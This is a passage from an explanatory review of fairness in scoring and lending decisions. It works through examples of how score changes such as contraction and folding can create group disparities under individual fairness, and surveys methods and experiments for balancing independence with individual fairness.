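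But the advertiser could replace the lower cluster's offer with a hostile message. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, a gap of 80 percentage points, which equals the earthmover distance. Everyone similar to the people in the lower cluster would get the same message, so none of them could point to a similar person who got a better one.

Räz shows how to produce a gap between groups by altering a score that is already individually fair. The method applies a function φ that never moves two scores further apart, so |φ(r) − φ(s)| ≤ |r − s|. If the original score is individually fair under the metric, the altered score is too.

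Some of these functions, such as adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by 0.8, can't create a gap in average score between two groups that started with the same average. Only a function that changes one part of the scale differently from another can do that.

A *local contraction* squeezes all the scores between t and t′ into a single score t\*, which lies somewhere in that interval, and shifts the other scores to close the gap:

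- φ(x) = x + (t\* − t) if x is below t
- φ(x) = t\* if x is between t and t′
- φ(x) = x − (t′ − t\*) if x is above t′

A change in scores can open a gap between two groups without moving any two people further apart. Suppose everyone in group a scores 0.7, while half of group b scores 0.5 and the other half scores 0.9, so both groups average 0.7. An adjustment then changes all scores from 0.5 through 0.7 to 0.5 and lowers higher scores by 0.2. Group a's average falls to 0.5. In group b, the lower half stays at 0.5 and the upper half falls to 0.7, so the average is 0.6, which is 0.1 above group a's. People who scored 0.5 and 0.7 were 0.2 apart and are now tied. Those who scored 0.7 and 0.9 are still 0.2 apart, and those who scored 0.5 and 0.9 have gone from 0.4 apart to 0.2.

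Räz proves that a contraction to the bottom of an interval lowers group a's average by at least as much as group b's if two conditions hold. The first is that group a has at least as large a share of its members as group b at every score in the interval. The second is that both groups have the same share of members above the interval. The example breaks the second condition, since half of group b scores above 0.7 and nobody in group a does. Räz notes that the second condition isn't necessary if the groups differ enough within the interval.

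The contraction can also change who gets a loan. Suppose each group has 100 members and the lender has money for 100 loans, which go to the highest scorers, with ties broken at random. Under the original scores, loans go to the 50 members of group b who score 0.9 and to 50 members of group a. After the contraction, the stronger half of group b still comes first, but the other 50 loans are assigned at random among the 150 people who now score 0.5. On average, group a gets about 33 of these loans and the weaker half of group b gets about 17, even though everyone in group a originally scored higher than anyone in that half.

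Moving the threshold can't repair this, because the lender no longer has a score that distinguishes the tied applicants. Moving it could repair a simpler manipulation that lowers everyone's score by the same amount, so that a group concentrated just above the threshold falls below it. Räz admits that this simpler manipulation works only if the manipulator controls the scores and the threshold stays fixed.

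### Folding

A contraction keeps people in the same order, apart from creating ties. *Folding* reverses the order of people within an interval:

- φ(x) = x if x is below t
- φ(x) = 2t − x if x is between t and t′
- φ(x) = x − 2(t′ − t) if x is above t′

If the scores are marked along a strip of paper, folding the strip into a zigzag at t and t′ cannot move any two marks further apart than they were when it was flat.

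In the same example, folding the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 moves group a from 0.7 to 0.3 and the stronger half of group b from 0.9 to 0.5. The weaker half of group b stays at 0.5, so group a now averages 0.3 and group b averages 0.5. If the lender again has money for 100 loans, group b gets all of them.

The gap of 0.20 is twice what the contraction produced, and Räz proves that folding doubles the gap in this way whenever the two conditions above hold. It is also the largest gap possible in this example, because every member of group a started 0.2 away from every member of group b, so the earthmover distance between their scores was 0.20. A manipulator who had to keep applicants in order could have produced a gap of at most 0.10.

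Folding can disrupt one group's ranking much more than another's. If 20 members of group a and 10 members of group b have different scores within the interval, folding reverses 190 pairs in group a and 45 in group b. A contraction would turn the same pairs into ties. An employer could use folding to rank a group's weaker candidates above its stronger ones, hire the weaker ones and later cite their poor results. This is a version of the "self-fulfilling prophecy", an abuse that Dwork and colleagues expected individual fairness to prevent.

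Both manipulations affect more than their targets. In the example, the stronger half of group b also loses points. Räz observes that the manipulator therefore has to care more about harming one group than about the effects on the others. If the groups have the same distribution of scores, any change to the scores affects both equally and no gap can appear, as the theorem implies for an earthmover distance of zero.

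### Innocent causes and the cost in accuracy

Räz considers contractions that preserve the order of scores the most natural of these changes. Someone could introduce one without intending harm, by normalising scores or sorting people into risk bins of equal size. A cap on scores is an even simpler case. If the lender in the example treated every score above 0.7 as 0.7, group a would keep its average and group b's would fall to 0.6.

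Sorting people into bins doesn't always preserve individual fairness. Two applicants who score 0.69 and 0.71 might end up in bins labelled 0.6 and 0.8, which moves their scores further apart. An auditor might notice this by comparing pairs near the edge of a bin. A local contraction avoids such jumps by lowering the scores of everyone above the interval it contracts.

Enforcing individual fairness might accidentally create a gap between groups. Training a model to treat similar people more alike may flatten its scores more in one range than in another, and a group concentrated in that range will be affected most. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing individual fairness without looking at group outcomes could worsen existing disparities.

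An innocent reason for folding is harder to find, because folding gives some people lower scores for being better. But an employer who marks down "overqualified" applicants folds the scale at one point, and may sincerely believe that they would soon leave.

To see what is lost by manipulating the scores, suppose the original scores were exactly right, so that 70% of people who scored 0.7 would repay, and likewise for the other scores. The groups are the same size. The table also includes versions in which the lender adds a constant to every altered score, which changes neither the gap between the groups nor the distances between people.

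| Score | Group a | Group b, weaker half | Group b, stronger half | Gap in averages | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Contraction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.220 |
| Contraction, plus 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.198 |
| Folding | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.310 |
| Folding, plus 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.220 |
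| Everyone at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |

The contraction increases the lender's error mostly by making scores too low on average. If the lender adds 0.15 to every score, its error is only about 4% higher than it was originally, which a developer could easily miss or attribute to a change in the applicants. Folding increases the error much more. Even with the best constant added, the lender would predict better by giving everyone the same score. The increase would be smaller if few people had scores in or above the folded interval. Räz argues that local changes like these can preserve some accuracy, whereas reversing the whole scale would ruin a good predictor.

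### Requiring independence separately

A lender could try to prevent these manipulations by strengthening individual fairness. Checking that applicants stay in the same order would detect folding, but Räz points out that it would miss contraction, so contraction may be more troublesome.

Ben-David and colleagues discuss *meritocratic fairness*, which requires that a rule not prefer less qualified people to more qualified ones. Folding violates this requirement. Under their formal condition, a tie between two unequally qualified people is also unfair, so a contraction would fail too. But so would almost any yes-or-no rule, because everyone it approves is tied.

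Another option is to forbid a rule from treating different people too much alike. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, calls this the inverse Lipschitz condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≥ d(x, y).

Eva thinks it is as well justified as the original condition in most situations. The two together would require differences in treatment to match the distances between people exactly, which rules out every contraction. This leaves a lender very little freedom, and sometimes no rule can satisfy both conditions. For example, if three applicants are all 0.5 apart from each other, their chances of approval cannot all differ by 0.5.

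A group test detects the contraction immediately from the averages of 0.5 and 0.6, while comparing pairs of applicants reveals nothing. Ben-David and colleagues argue that this is the basic difference between the two kinds of fairness, since two people are enough to prove that a rule violates the Lipschitz condition, but no small set of people can prove that it violates a group criterion. After the contraction, a member of group a who wanted to complain would have no similar person to point to.

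Räz concludes that independence is a separate requirement that organisations need to enforce separately. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) also supports this conclusion, and describes both kinds of fairness as forms of stability. A rule is individually fair if a small change in one person's features changes their result only a little. It satisfies independence if its overall approval rate stays the same when the mix of groups in the population changes.

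The rule that gave the two types of applicant chances of 0.25 and 0.75 has the first kind of stability but not the second. If a share π of the population belongs to group a, its overall approval rate is

0.45 + 0.10 × π.

If a lender moved from a town where everyone belonged to group a to one where everyone belonged to group b, its approval rate would fall from 55% to 45%. This drop of 10 percentage points is the gap between the groups.

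Like independence, Eva's base rate tracking would detect the contraction. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Both groups in the example have a base rate of 70%, so average scores of 0.5 and 0.6 fail the test. But the lender with 30 applicants would pass, because its average scores of 0.6 and 0.4 match the base rates. Someone who objects to manipulated scores, but not to every difference between groups, might prefer this test.

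Independence in Räz's proofs requires only equal average scores, which is weaker than requiring the same distribution of scores in every group. The example failed the stricter standard before anyone altered the scores, since everyone in group a scored 0.7 and nobody in group b did. If the two distributions had been identical, no contraction, fold or threshold could have separated the groups, because every change would have affected the same share of each group. An auditor who wants that protection should compare the whole distributions of scores.

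## When the groups differ: what can be satisfied together

The earthmover theorem guarantees similar approval rates only when two groups look alike under the similarity metric. When they don't, a lender can still satisfy both independence and individual fairness by approving everyone, refusing everyone or giving everyone the same chance in a lottery.

None of these rules uses what the lender knows about who would repay. It is harder to tell whether a rule can satisfy both requirements and still predict well.

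Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, argue that accuracy matters for fairness too. A lottery ignores people's qualifications, which is arguably unfair. An accurate rule must also select carefully in every group, so a firm can't satisfy independence by choosing its minority candidates at random. They therefore take the most accurate rule that satisfies independence and ask whether it is also individually fair. This is a narrower question than whether any useful rule can satisfy both kinds of fairness.

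### The rule that changes scores least

Suppose a lender already has scores from a trained model and wants to adjust them so that every group has the same distribution. The best adjustment, if the original scores are good predictions, is the one that changes them least, measured by the average squared change. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out what it looks like when scores vary continuously:

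1. Find the person's rank within their own group, for example the 70th percentile.
2. Look up the score at that rank in every group.
3. Average those scores, weighting each group by its share of the population.

They illustrate this with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 25% of job candidates, and the 70th percentile of market salaries is $40,000 in the minority and $50,000 in the majority. A candidate at that percentile in either group would get the weighted average, 0.25 × $40,000 + 0.75 × $50,000 = $47,500. The adjustment never changes the order of people within a group.

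Xu and Strohmer describe this as fairness based on relative similarity, because people with similar positions in their own groups get similar results. They base their definition of individual fairness on absolute similarity, which is the similarity of people's scores regardless of group.

For example, two groups of equal size might have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, with the first group averaging 60 and the second 70. A rule that adds 5 points to everyone in the first group and subtracts 5 from everyone in the second brings both averages to 65. But if one person from each group originally scored 65, the person from the first group now has 70 and the person from the second has 60.

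### Why no Lipschitz constant is large enough

The looser form of the Lipschitz condition lets two people's results differ by up to K times the distance between them, where K is a constant. A larger K makes the condition easier to satisfy, but it doesn't help here, because the two people who scored 65 are at distance 0. K times 0 is 0, so their results would have to be equal, and they are 10 points apart.

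Xu and Strohmer prove that this always happens under two assumptions:

1. The original scores do not already satisfy independence.
2. The adjustment covers every possible score in every group, including scores that nobody in the group has had so far.

Partial adjustments fail too. If the lender moved everyone by only half a point, the two people would get 65.5 and 64.5, which is still too far apart for people at distance 0. The result also holds when the metric compares people's features instead of their scores, as long as the model gives people with the same features the same score.

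The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 50 to 60 in one group and from 70 to 80 in the other, and the groups are again equal in size. The rule adds 10 points in the first group and subtracts 10 in the second. The closest two people from different groups, at 60 and 70, swap scores and remain 10 apart, and no other pair ends up further apart than before. Among the people who actually exist, the rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1.

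Under the theorem, this still counts as a failure, because a future member of the first group might score 70 and receive 80, while a member of the second group with the same score receives 60. Xu and Strohmer reply that a good predictor has to handle anyone who might apply. That is reasonable for a lender that expects new applicants every day, but less so for a committee choosing from a fixed list.

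The theorem also assumes a metric that ignores group membership. A regulator might believe that the first group's scores are 5 points too low and the second group's 5 points too high, much as the university in the earlier example believed that Ben's test score understated his ability. If the metric corrects for this, the two people who scored 65 are 10 points apart, and so are their results, so the least-change rule passes with K = 1. Independence therefore conflicts here with one particular view of who counts as similar.

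### Why adding noise does not help

Randomized decisions are what make individual fairness possible for yes-or-no rules, so it is natural to hope that they could remove this conflict too. Xu and Strohmer show that they don't improve on the least-change rule when scores vary continuously, because the best adjustment is then unique and involves no chance. (If scores take only a few values, the best rule may have to use a lottery to split up people who are tied.)

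A lender could accept some loss of accuracy and add random noise to the adjusted scores anyway. Xu and Strohmer prove that two kinds of noise leave the conflict in place:

- **Noise that averages zero for each person.** The person from the first group still gets 70 on average and the person from the second group 60, so their expected results differ.
- **Noise with the same distribution in both groups.** If the lender tosses a coin and adds or subtracts 5 points, the first person gets 75 or 65 and the second gets 65 or 55. One distribution is a shifted copy of the other, so any metric that compares distributions puts them some distance apart.

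In both cases the two people started at distance 0, and any difference at all violates the condition.

These results don't cover noise that systematically pushes one group's results up and the other's down. In the extreme, the lender could discard the adjusted scores and give everyone a random draw from the same distribution, which would satisfy both requirements only because it is a lottery.

### Allowing a tolerance

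(ε, δ)-individual fairness is more forgiving, because even two people with identical scores may get results that differ by anything less than δ. Xu and Strohmer prove that the least-change rule satisfies it if no score moves by more than

(δ − ε)/2.

Two people who start less than ε apart end up less than δ apart, because the adjustment moves each of them by at most (δ − ε)/2. Even if they move in opposite directions, the distance between them grows by at most δ − ε.

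In the example with averages of 60 and 70, everyone's score moves by 5 points, so δ − ε must be at least 10. If ε is 2, δ must be at least 12. Someone in the first group who scored 66 gets 71, and someone in the second group who scored 64.1 gets 59.1. Their scores were 1.9 points apart and are now 11.9 apart, which is just within the limit if δ is 12. Xu and Strohmer use two groups like these to argue that the condition can't be relaxed without further assumptions about the scores.

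When the groups differ in size, however, the condition can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the first group makes up 90% of the population. The common average is then 61, so the first group gains 1 point and the second loses 9. The largest change is 9, so the condition requires δ − ε to be at least 18. But two people who start less than ε apart can never end up more than ε + 10 apart, because one gains 1 point and the other loses 9, so a difference of 10 between δ and ε would be enough, as before. A lender whose rule fails the condition should therefore check the actual pairs before concluding that the rule is unfair.

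If the lender can't meet the condition, it can move everyone only part of the way:

new score = (1 − t) × original score + t × fully adjusted score,

where t runs from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for full independence. Xu and Strohmer's earlier *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) proves that these partial adjustments are the best available compromises. For any given remaining difference between the groups, measured by a version of the earthmover distance, no other rule changes the scores less. Such a set of best compromises is a *Pareto frontier*.

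A partial adjustment moves each score by t times the full change. If L is the largest full change, the guarantee covers values of t up to (δ − ε)/(2L). In the example with equal-sized groups, L is 5. If δ − ε is 4, t can be at most 4/10, so the lender can remove up to 40% of the gap.

| δ − ε | Share of the gap removed | Group averages | Results for two people who scored 65 | Added squared error |
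|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 and 70 | 65 and 65 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 61 and 69 | 66 and 64 | 1 |
| 4 | 40% | 62 and 68 | 67 and 63 | 4 |
| 7 | 70% | 63.5 and 66.5 | 68.5 and 61.5 | 12.25 |
| 10 | 100% | 65 and 65 | 70 and 60 | 25 |

The last column assumes that the original scores were the best possible predictions. Error then grows with the square of the adjustment, so closing the first 40% of the gap adds 4 units of squared error and closing the remaining 60% adds 21. A lender that stops partway loses much less accuracy than one that requires full independence.

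The fourth column shows how the tolerance affects individuals. To reach full independence in this example, the lender has to let two people with the same score end up 10 points apart, the same as the initial gap between the group averages. This may satisfy a formal definition of individual fairness with a tolerance, but the person who gets 60 could reasonably doubt that the definition protects them.

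### Experiments on law students and communities

Xu and Strohmer applied their results to two datasets. LSAC contains records of 20,454 law students, and the task was to predict the grades of white and non-white students. CRIME covers the same American communities that Kearns and colleagues used. The task was to predict the crime rate, and the two groups were communities where African Americans made up more than 30% of the population and communities where they made up less. In a third test, the models predicted 11 figures at once for each community, mostly about housing.

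For each task they trained a linear regression and a small neural network, then calculated how far the adjustment would have to move the predictions. The typical change in the table is the square root of the average squared change.

| Task and model | Typical change | Largest change, L | δ − ε that guarantees full adjustment (2L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC, regression | 0.074 | 0.959 | 1.92 |
| LSAC, network | 0.084 | 1.265 | 2.53 |
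| CRIME, regression | 0.146 | 1.045 | 2.09 |
| CRIME, network | 0.150 | 1.385 | 2.77 |
| CRIME, 11 figures, regression | 0.278 | 3.396 | 6.79 |
| CRIME, 11 figures, network | 0.281 | 5.765 | 11.53 |

They then considered tolerances of 30%, 60% and 90% of the amounts in the last column, and reported that the first 30%, 60% and 90% of the adjustment, respectively, were compatible with individual fairness. These percentages follow from the theorem by arithmetic, so the experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The experiments also don't show how far apart similar people ended up.

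The largest change is between 7 and 21 times the typical one, partly because Xu and Strohmer calculated an upper limit instead of finding the person whose score moved most. They added the largest shift in a group's average to the most that stretching or squeezing a group's scores could move the most extreme score. This makes the guarantee very cautious. If every law student's predicted grade moved by 0.074, a tolerance of 0.15 would be enough for full adjustment under the regression, instead of 1.92. Some students' grades surely move more than that, but an organisation with its own data could calculate each person's change.

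The adjustment in these calculations was also approximate. It shifts and stretches each group's predictions until their averages and spreads match, which makes the predictions fully independent of group membership only if the groups' distributions have the same shape.

So far the comparison has been between people's scores before and after adjustment. Xu and Strohmer also give a guarantee in terms of the original features, for a model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition before anyone adjusts it. The regression on law students did so with K = 0.1265, so two students at distance 1 had predicted grades at most 0.1265 apart. After the first 30% of the adjustment, the guaranteed limit for these two students is

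0.1265 + 0.3 × 1.92 = 0.70.

More than four fifths of that allowance comes from the adjustment, so training a smoother model would hardly tighten the guarantee.

### Does independence always require group-specific adjustment?

Benítez-Peña and colleagues make a stronger claim in their 2026 review. They write that if a model's predictions violate independence, correcting them "necessarily requires" a transformation that depends on the protected attribute. They conclude that enforcing independence creates inconsistencies between individuals whenever there are disparities between groups. Their argument starts from the least-change rule and is correct for that rule under Xu and Strohmer's assumptions, but it is wrong as a statement about all rules. A constant rule is one exception, and other exceptions keep some accuracy.

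Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants with scores from 1 to 4.

| Original score | Group a | Group b | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 3 |

The original scores violate independence because they average 2.3 in group a and 2.7 in group b. If the lender merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, half of each group has the lower score and half has the higher one, so independence holds exactly. The lender doesn't need to know anyone's group to do this. People with the same original score get the same merged score, and no two people's scores end up further apart than before, so the merged scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition with K = 1.

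This doesn't contradict Xu and Strohmer's theorem, because merging isn't the most accurate way to achieve independence. To see how much accuracy merging loses, suppose that people who score 1, 2, 3 and 4 repay 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in both groups, and that the lender has money for 50 loans.

| Rule | Loans to group a | Loans to group b | Loans repaid, on average | Same chance for the same score? |
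|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores: lend to everyone who scored 4 | 20 | 30 | 40 | yes |
| Group-specific: lend to the top 25 in each group | 25 | 25 | 39 | no |
| Merged scores: lottery among those who scored 3 or 4 | 25 | 25 | 35 | yes |
| Lottery among all applicants | 25 | 25 | 25 | yes |

In the third and fourth rows, the loans to each group are averages. Using the merged scores yields five fewer repaid loans than using the original scores, but many more than a lottery among everyone. The group-specific rule yields only one fewer than the original scores. It does this by lending to five people in group a who scored 3 while refusing five people in group b who scored 4.

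The cost depends on how many loans the lender can make. With money for 100, it would lend to everyone who scored 3 or 4 under either the original or the merged scores, and merging would cost nothing. The cost also depends on how strict the metric is. In the example, an applicant's chance of a loan jumps from 0 to 50% between scores of 2 and 3. This jump is acceptable only if the metric places applicants one point apart at a distance of at least 0.5. Under a stricter metric, the lender would have to give some loans to low scorers.

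If the scores are themselves predictions of an amount, such as thousands of dollars of profit, merging loses more accuracy. It adds 0.5 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.1 for the least-change rule and 1.25 for giving everyone the average of 2.5. The lender could halve the error added by merging if it used merged scores of 1.5 and 3.5, but people who scored 2 and 3 would then be twice as far apart as before, which would require K = 2.

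*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) proves that, among rules that approve the same share of each group, the most accurate uses a separate threshold for each group, because it picks the people most likely to repay within each one. A rule that can't see group membership can at best match its accuracy.

### How far the exception reaches

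Merging works in the example because both groups have the same share of people above a cutoff between 2 and 3. Many pairs of groups have no such cutoff. In the bell-curve example with averages of 60 and 70, the second group has a larger share of people above the cutoff wherever it is set. A rule that uses only the score, and never ranks a lower scorer above a higher one, can then achieve independence only by giving everyone the same result.

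If the rule may ignore the order of scores, another solution is to score people by their distance from 65, above or below. By symmetry, both groups then have the same distribution, and no two people end up further apart than before, so both requirements hold. But people who scored 55 and 75 are now tied, the new score contains no information about which of them is more likely to repay, and the lender would do no better than with a lottery.

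Most models use many features, which gives a rule that doesn't use group membership more ways to achieve independence. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) shows that a rule that achieves independence this way can't keep everyone in a group in strict order of predicted outcome. It must create ties, as merging does, or rank some people above others with better predicted outcomes. The result assumes that the best predictions violate independence and that nobody's features reveal their group with certainty.

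Divol and Gaucher also describe the most accurate rule of this kind for two groups. It uses a person's predicted outcome and an estimate, based on their other features, of how likely they are to belong to each group. The rule therefore relies on inferring the protected attribute, even though the attribute is not an input. This makes the claim by Benítez-Peña and colleagues closer to true for the most accurate rules than for rules in general.

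Guessing a protected attribute can be worse for individuals than using it openly. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired people solely for their work experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. They trained a model to hire both at similar rates without seeing anyone's sex, and it learned to use hair length, which had nothing to do with the job. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the unconstrained model would have rejected. Two women with the same experience could get different decisions because one had longer hair, so the model would fail any test of individual fairness that compared applicants by experience.

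## Building a rule that balances independence and individual fairness

When groups differ, a rule that predicts well can rarely satisfy both independence and individual fairness exactly, so a designer has to relax something. Some methods compare people only within the same group, some change the similarity metric, and others allow small violations of both criteria.

### Comparing people only within their own group

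In the earlier example of two credit-score clusters from Dwork and colleagues, nearly the whole minority is in the lower cluster. An individually fair rule must treat everyone in a cluster almost alike, so let m₀ and m₁ be the chances of a good loan offer in the lower and higher clusters, and let w be the share of the majority in the lower one. If the whole minority is in the lower cluster, independence requires

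m₀ = w × m₀ + (1 − w) × m₁,

which means that m₁ = m₀. Everyone gets the same chance, and the lender's information about credit is useless.

Their alternative, *fair affirmative action*, keeps independence and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but drops it for pairs of people from different groups. They think this also makes sense if the metric is less reliable between groups than within them. The method has four steps:

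1. Match each member of group a with one or more members of group b, using probabilities. Overall, the matches must cover group b evenly, and the average distance between matched people must be as small as possible.
2. Add the lender's losses on each member of group a to its losses on the people they match.
3. Find the individually fair rule for group b that minimises these combined losses.
4. Give each member of group a the average treatment of their matches.

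Suppose three applicants in group a score 50, 60 and 70, and three in group b score 60, 70 and 80. The distance between two people is the difference in their scores divided by 100. The simplest way to match the groups is by rank, pairing 50 with 60, 60 with 70 and 70 with 80. In step 2, the lender must consider each pair together. If it expects to gain $300 by lending to the applicant in group b who scored 60 and to lose $200 by lending to the one in group a who scored 50, it counts the pair as a gain of $100. Suppose step 3 gives the members of group b chances of a loan of 40%, 50% and 60%.

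| Applicant | Chance with rank matching | Chance with the published matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, score 50 | 40% | 48% |
| Group a, score 60 | 50% | 50% |
| Group a, score 70 | 60% | 52% |
| Group b, score 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Group b, score 70 | 50% | 50% |
| Group b, score 80 | 60% | 60% |

Both groups average 50% in each column. Dwork and colleagues prove that the groups' results are equal up to a tolerance the designer chooses, and that the Lipschitz condition holds within each group.

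The second guarantee limits the unfairness between groups. Each member of group a is compared with the person in group b for whom the difference in treatment most exceeds the distance between them. The average of these excesses is at most the average distance between matched people, which is 0.10 for the rank match, because each member of group a gets the same treatment as their match, who isn't far away. In the example, the two applicants who scored 60 are at distance 0, but their chances differ by 10 percentage points. The average excess is only about 0.03, because the applicant who scored 50 is well within the limit.

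But the published linear program doesn't allow the rank match, because it applies the Lipschitz condition to the match itself. The applicants in group a who scored 50 and 60 are 0.1 apart, so the probabilities that determine their matches may differ by at most 0.1. Rank matching gives them entirely different matches, a difference of 1, so the program has to randomise much more. One of its best solutions matches the applicant who scored 50 with the three members of group b with probabilities of about 43%, 33% and 23%, reverses those probabilities for the one who scored 70, and matches the one who scored 60 with all three equally. The average distance rises to about 0.116.

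The last column of the table shows that chances of a loan still differ within group b but are nearly equal within group a. Dwork and colleagues say that matching people with others similar to them protects a group against a lender that deliberately picks its weaker members. The protection is weak here, because the strongest member of group a has only a 4-point advantage over the weakest.

The condition prevents rank matching from magnifying small differences in score. If group a had scored 50, 51 and 52, rank matching would have turned a one-point difference in score into a 10-point difference in the chance of a loan. A designer could instead apply the condition to the final chances, which would allow rank matching for the original scores but forbid it for these.

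### Changing the metric

Dwork and colleagues also suggest keeping the Lipschitz condition and changing the distances. The designer looks for a new metric that stays as close as possible to the old one but makes the earthmover distance between the groups small. Every individually fair rule then nearly satisfies independence, so the lender can choose whichever one suits it best.

In the example, the designer could add 10 points to every score in group a before measuring distances. This would make the two groups coincide and reduce the earthmover distance from 0.10 to 0. Adding only 5 points would leave a distance of 0.05 and allow a gap of up to 5 percentage points in approval rates. Neither change affects distances within a group.

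Dwork and colleagues connect this to one justification for affirmative action, that scores don't fully reflect potential when people have had unequal access to resources. On that view, the strongest people in one group resemble the strongest people in the other, even if their scores differ.

Like the least-change rule in the previous section, the rank-matched chances pass under the new metric and fail under the old one. Reviewers of such a rule should therefore ask for both sets of distances and the reason for changing the metric.

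### Penalties during training

Most published methods keep the metric and relax exactness. A program trains the model to minimise

prediction error + λ_G × group unfairness + λ_I × individual unfairness.

Group unfairness might be measured by the difference between the groups' average scores. Some methods instead train an *adversary*, a second model that predicts people's groups from their scores, and penalise the first model when those predictions are accurate. Individual unfairness is often measured by the differences between similar people's scores, with more similar pairs counting for more. The weights λ_G and λ_I set how much error the designer will accept to reduce each kind of unfairness. A weight of zero leaves that kind out of the program.

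The previous section's example of two equal-sized groups with the same spread and averages of 60 and 70 shows how the weights interact. Suppose the program can only add s points to everyone in the first group and subtract s from everyone in the second. The squared error grows by s², the gap between the averages becomes 10 − 2s, and two people from different groups who had the same score end up 2s apart. If each penalty is the square of its gap, the best shift is

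s = 20λ_G / (1 + 4λ_G + 4λ_I).

| λ_G | λ_I | Gap between group averages | Gap between people with the same original score | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

The two gaps always add up to 10 points, so raising both weights together can't remove both gaps and only makes accuracy matter less. Full independence would require an infinite λ_G. A real model has more freedom because it can rely less on features that separate the groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that tuning the weights often finds settings that improve both kinds of fairness.

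They also found little guidance on how to choose the weights. A regulator or an applicant could not check what a weight of 4 means, since its effect depends on the data and on how the designer measures each kind of unfairness. A fixed tolerance is easier to explain. Wu and colleagues propose minimising a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small distance of each other, such as 5 percent when predicting reoffending. The designer still has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, but must do so openly.

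### Learned representations

Another approach, from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), changes the data that the model receives. It replaces each person's record with their probabilities of belonging to a few *prototypes*, or typical profiles. Training pushes the two groups to have the same average probability for every prototype, while keeping as much other information about people as possible. If those averages match, and each person's score is the sum of fixed prototype values weighted by their probabilities, then the average score is also the same in both groups. Similar people get similar probabilities, so their scores are similar too.

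The merged scores in the previous section work in much the same way and have a similar drawback, because the model can no longer use differences between people who share a profile.

In 2019 Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum took a different approach with *iFair*, which builds a new representation meant to preserve the distances between people, as measured without their protected attributes. Benítez-Peña and colleagues state this goal as a limit ε on how much any distance may change. This limit protects individuals but can't do much for independence, because the earthmover distance between two groups can't change by more than ε either, so groups that started far apart will remain so.

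### Spreading scores through a graph

A graph can make similar people's scores more alike without a new representation. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) link each person to others and repeatedly move everyone's score part of the way towards their neighbours' scores. For example, if someone scores 0.3, their neighbours average 0.5 and the strength is 0.3, one simple round moves the score 30% of the way, to 0.36. Adding rounds or increasing the strength brings neighbours' scores closer together but usually makes them less accurate.

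The choice of links determines which kind of fairness the method promotes. A *nearest-neighbour graph* joins each person to the people with the most similar features. A *group graph* adds an artificial point for each group, joins it to every member of that group and joins these points to each other, so that the group averages move closer together. A designer can also combine the two graphs.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested these graphs on three data sets, with ordinary logistic regression as the baseline. German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers, grouped as older than 25 or not. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants, grouped as African American or not. Adult has 30,162 records of people's incomes, and the groups were men and women. Inconsistency in the table is 1 minus the consistency score, calculated with five neighbours, so lower is better.

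| Data set and model | Accuracy | Gap between groups' rates of positive predictions | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, ordinary model | 79.3% | 26.3% | 34.9% |
| German Credit, nearest-neighbour graph | 77.6% | 13.1% | 30.4% |
| German Credit, group graph | 76.6% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| COMPAS, ordinary model | 95.5% | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| COMPAS, nearest-neighbour graph | 95.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
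| COMPAS, group graph | 95.5% | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| Adult, ordinary model | 80.5% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Adult, nearest-neighbour graph | 80.9% | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| Adult, group graph | 73.4% | 1.7% | 3.5% |

On German Credit, the nearest-neighbour graph halved the gap between groups and improved consistency, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. On Adult, the same graph more than doubled both kinds of unfairness. The paper recommends nearest-neighbour graphs in general, based on a table that it describes as covering all three data sets. However, the table matches only the German Credit results.

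The group graph may have achieved fairness on Adult mostly by giving nearly everyone the same answer. About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. The group graph was right 73.4% of the time. The accuracy on COMPAS, by contrast, is suspiciously high. Other work on these data reports accuracy of around 67%, so a figure above 95% suggests that some of the features revealed the outcome.

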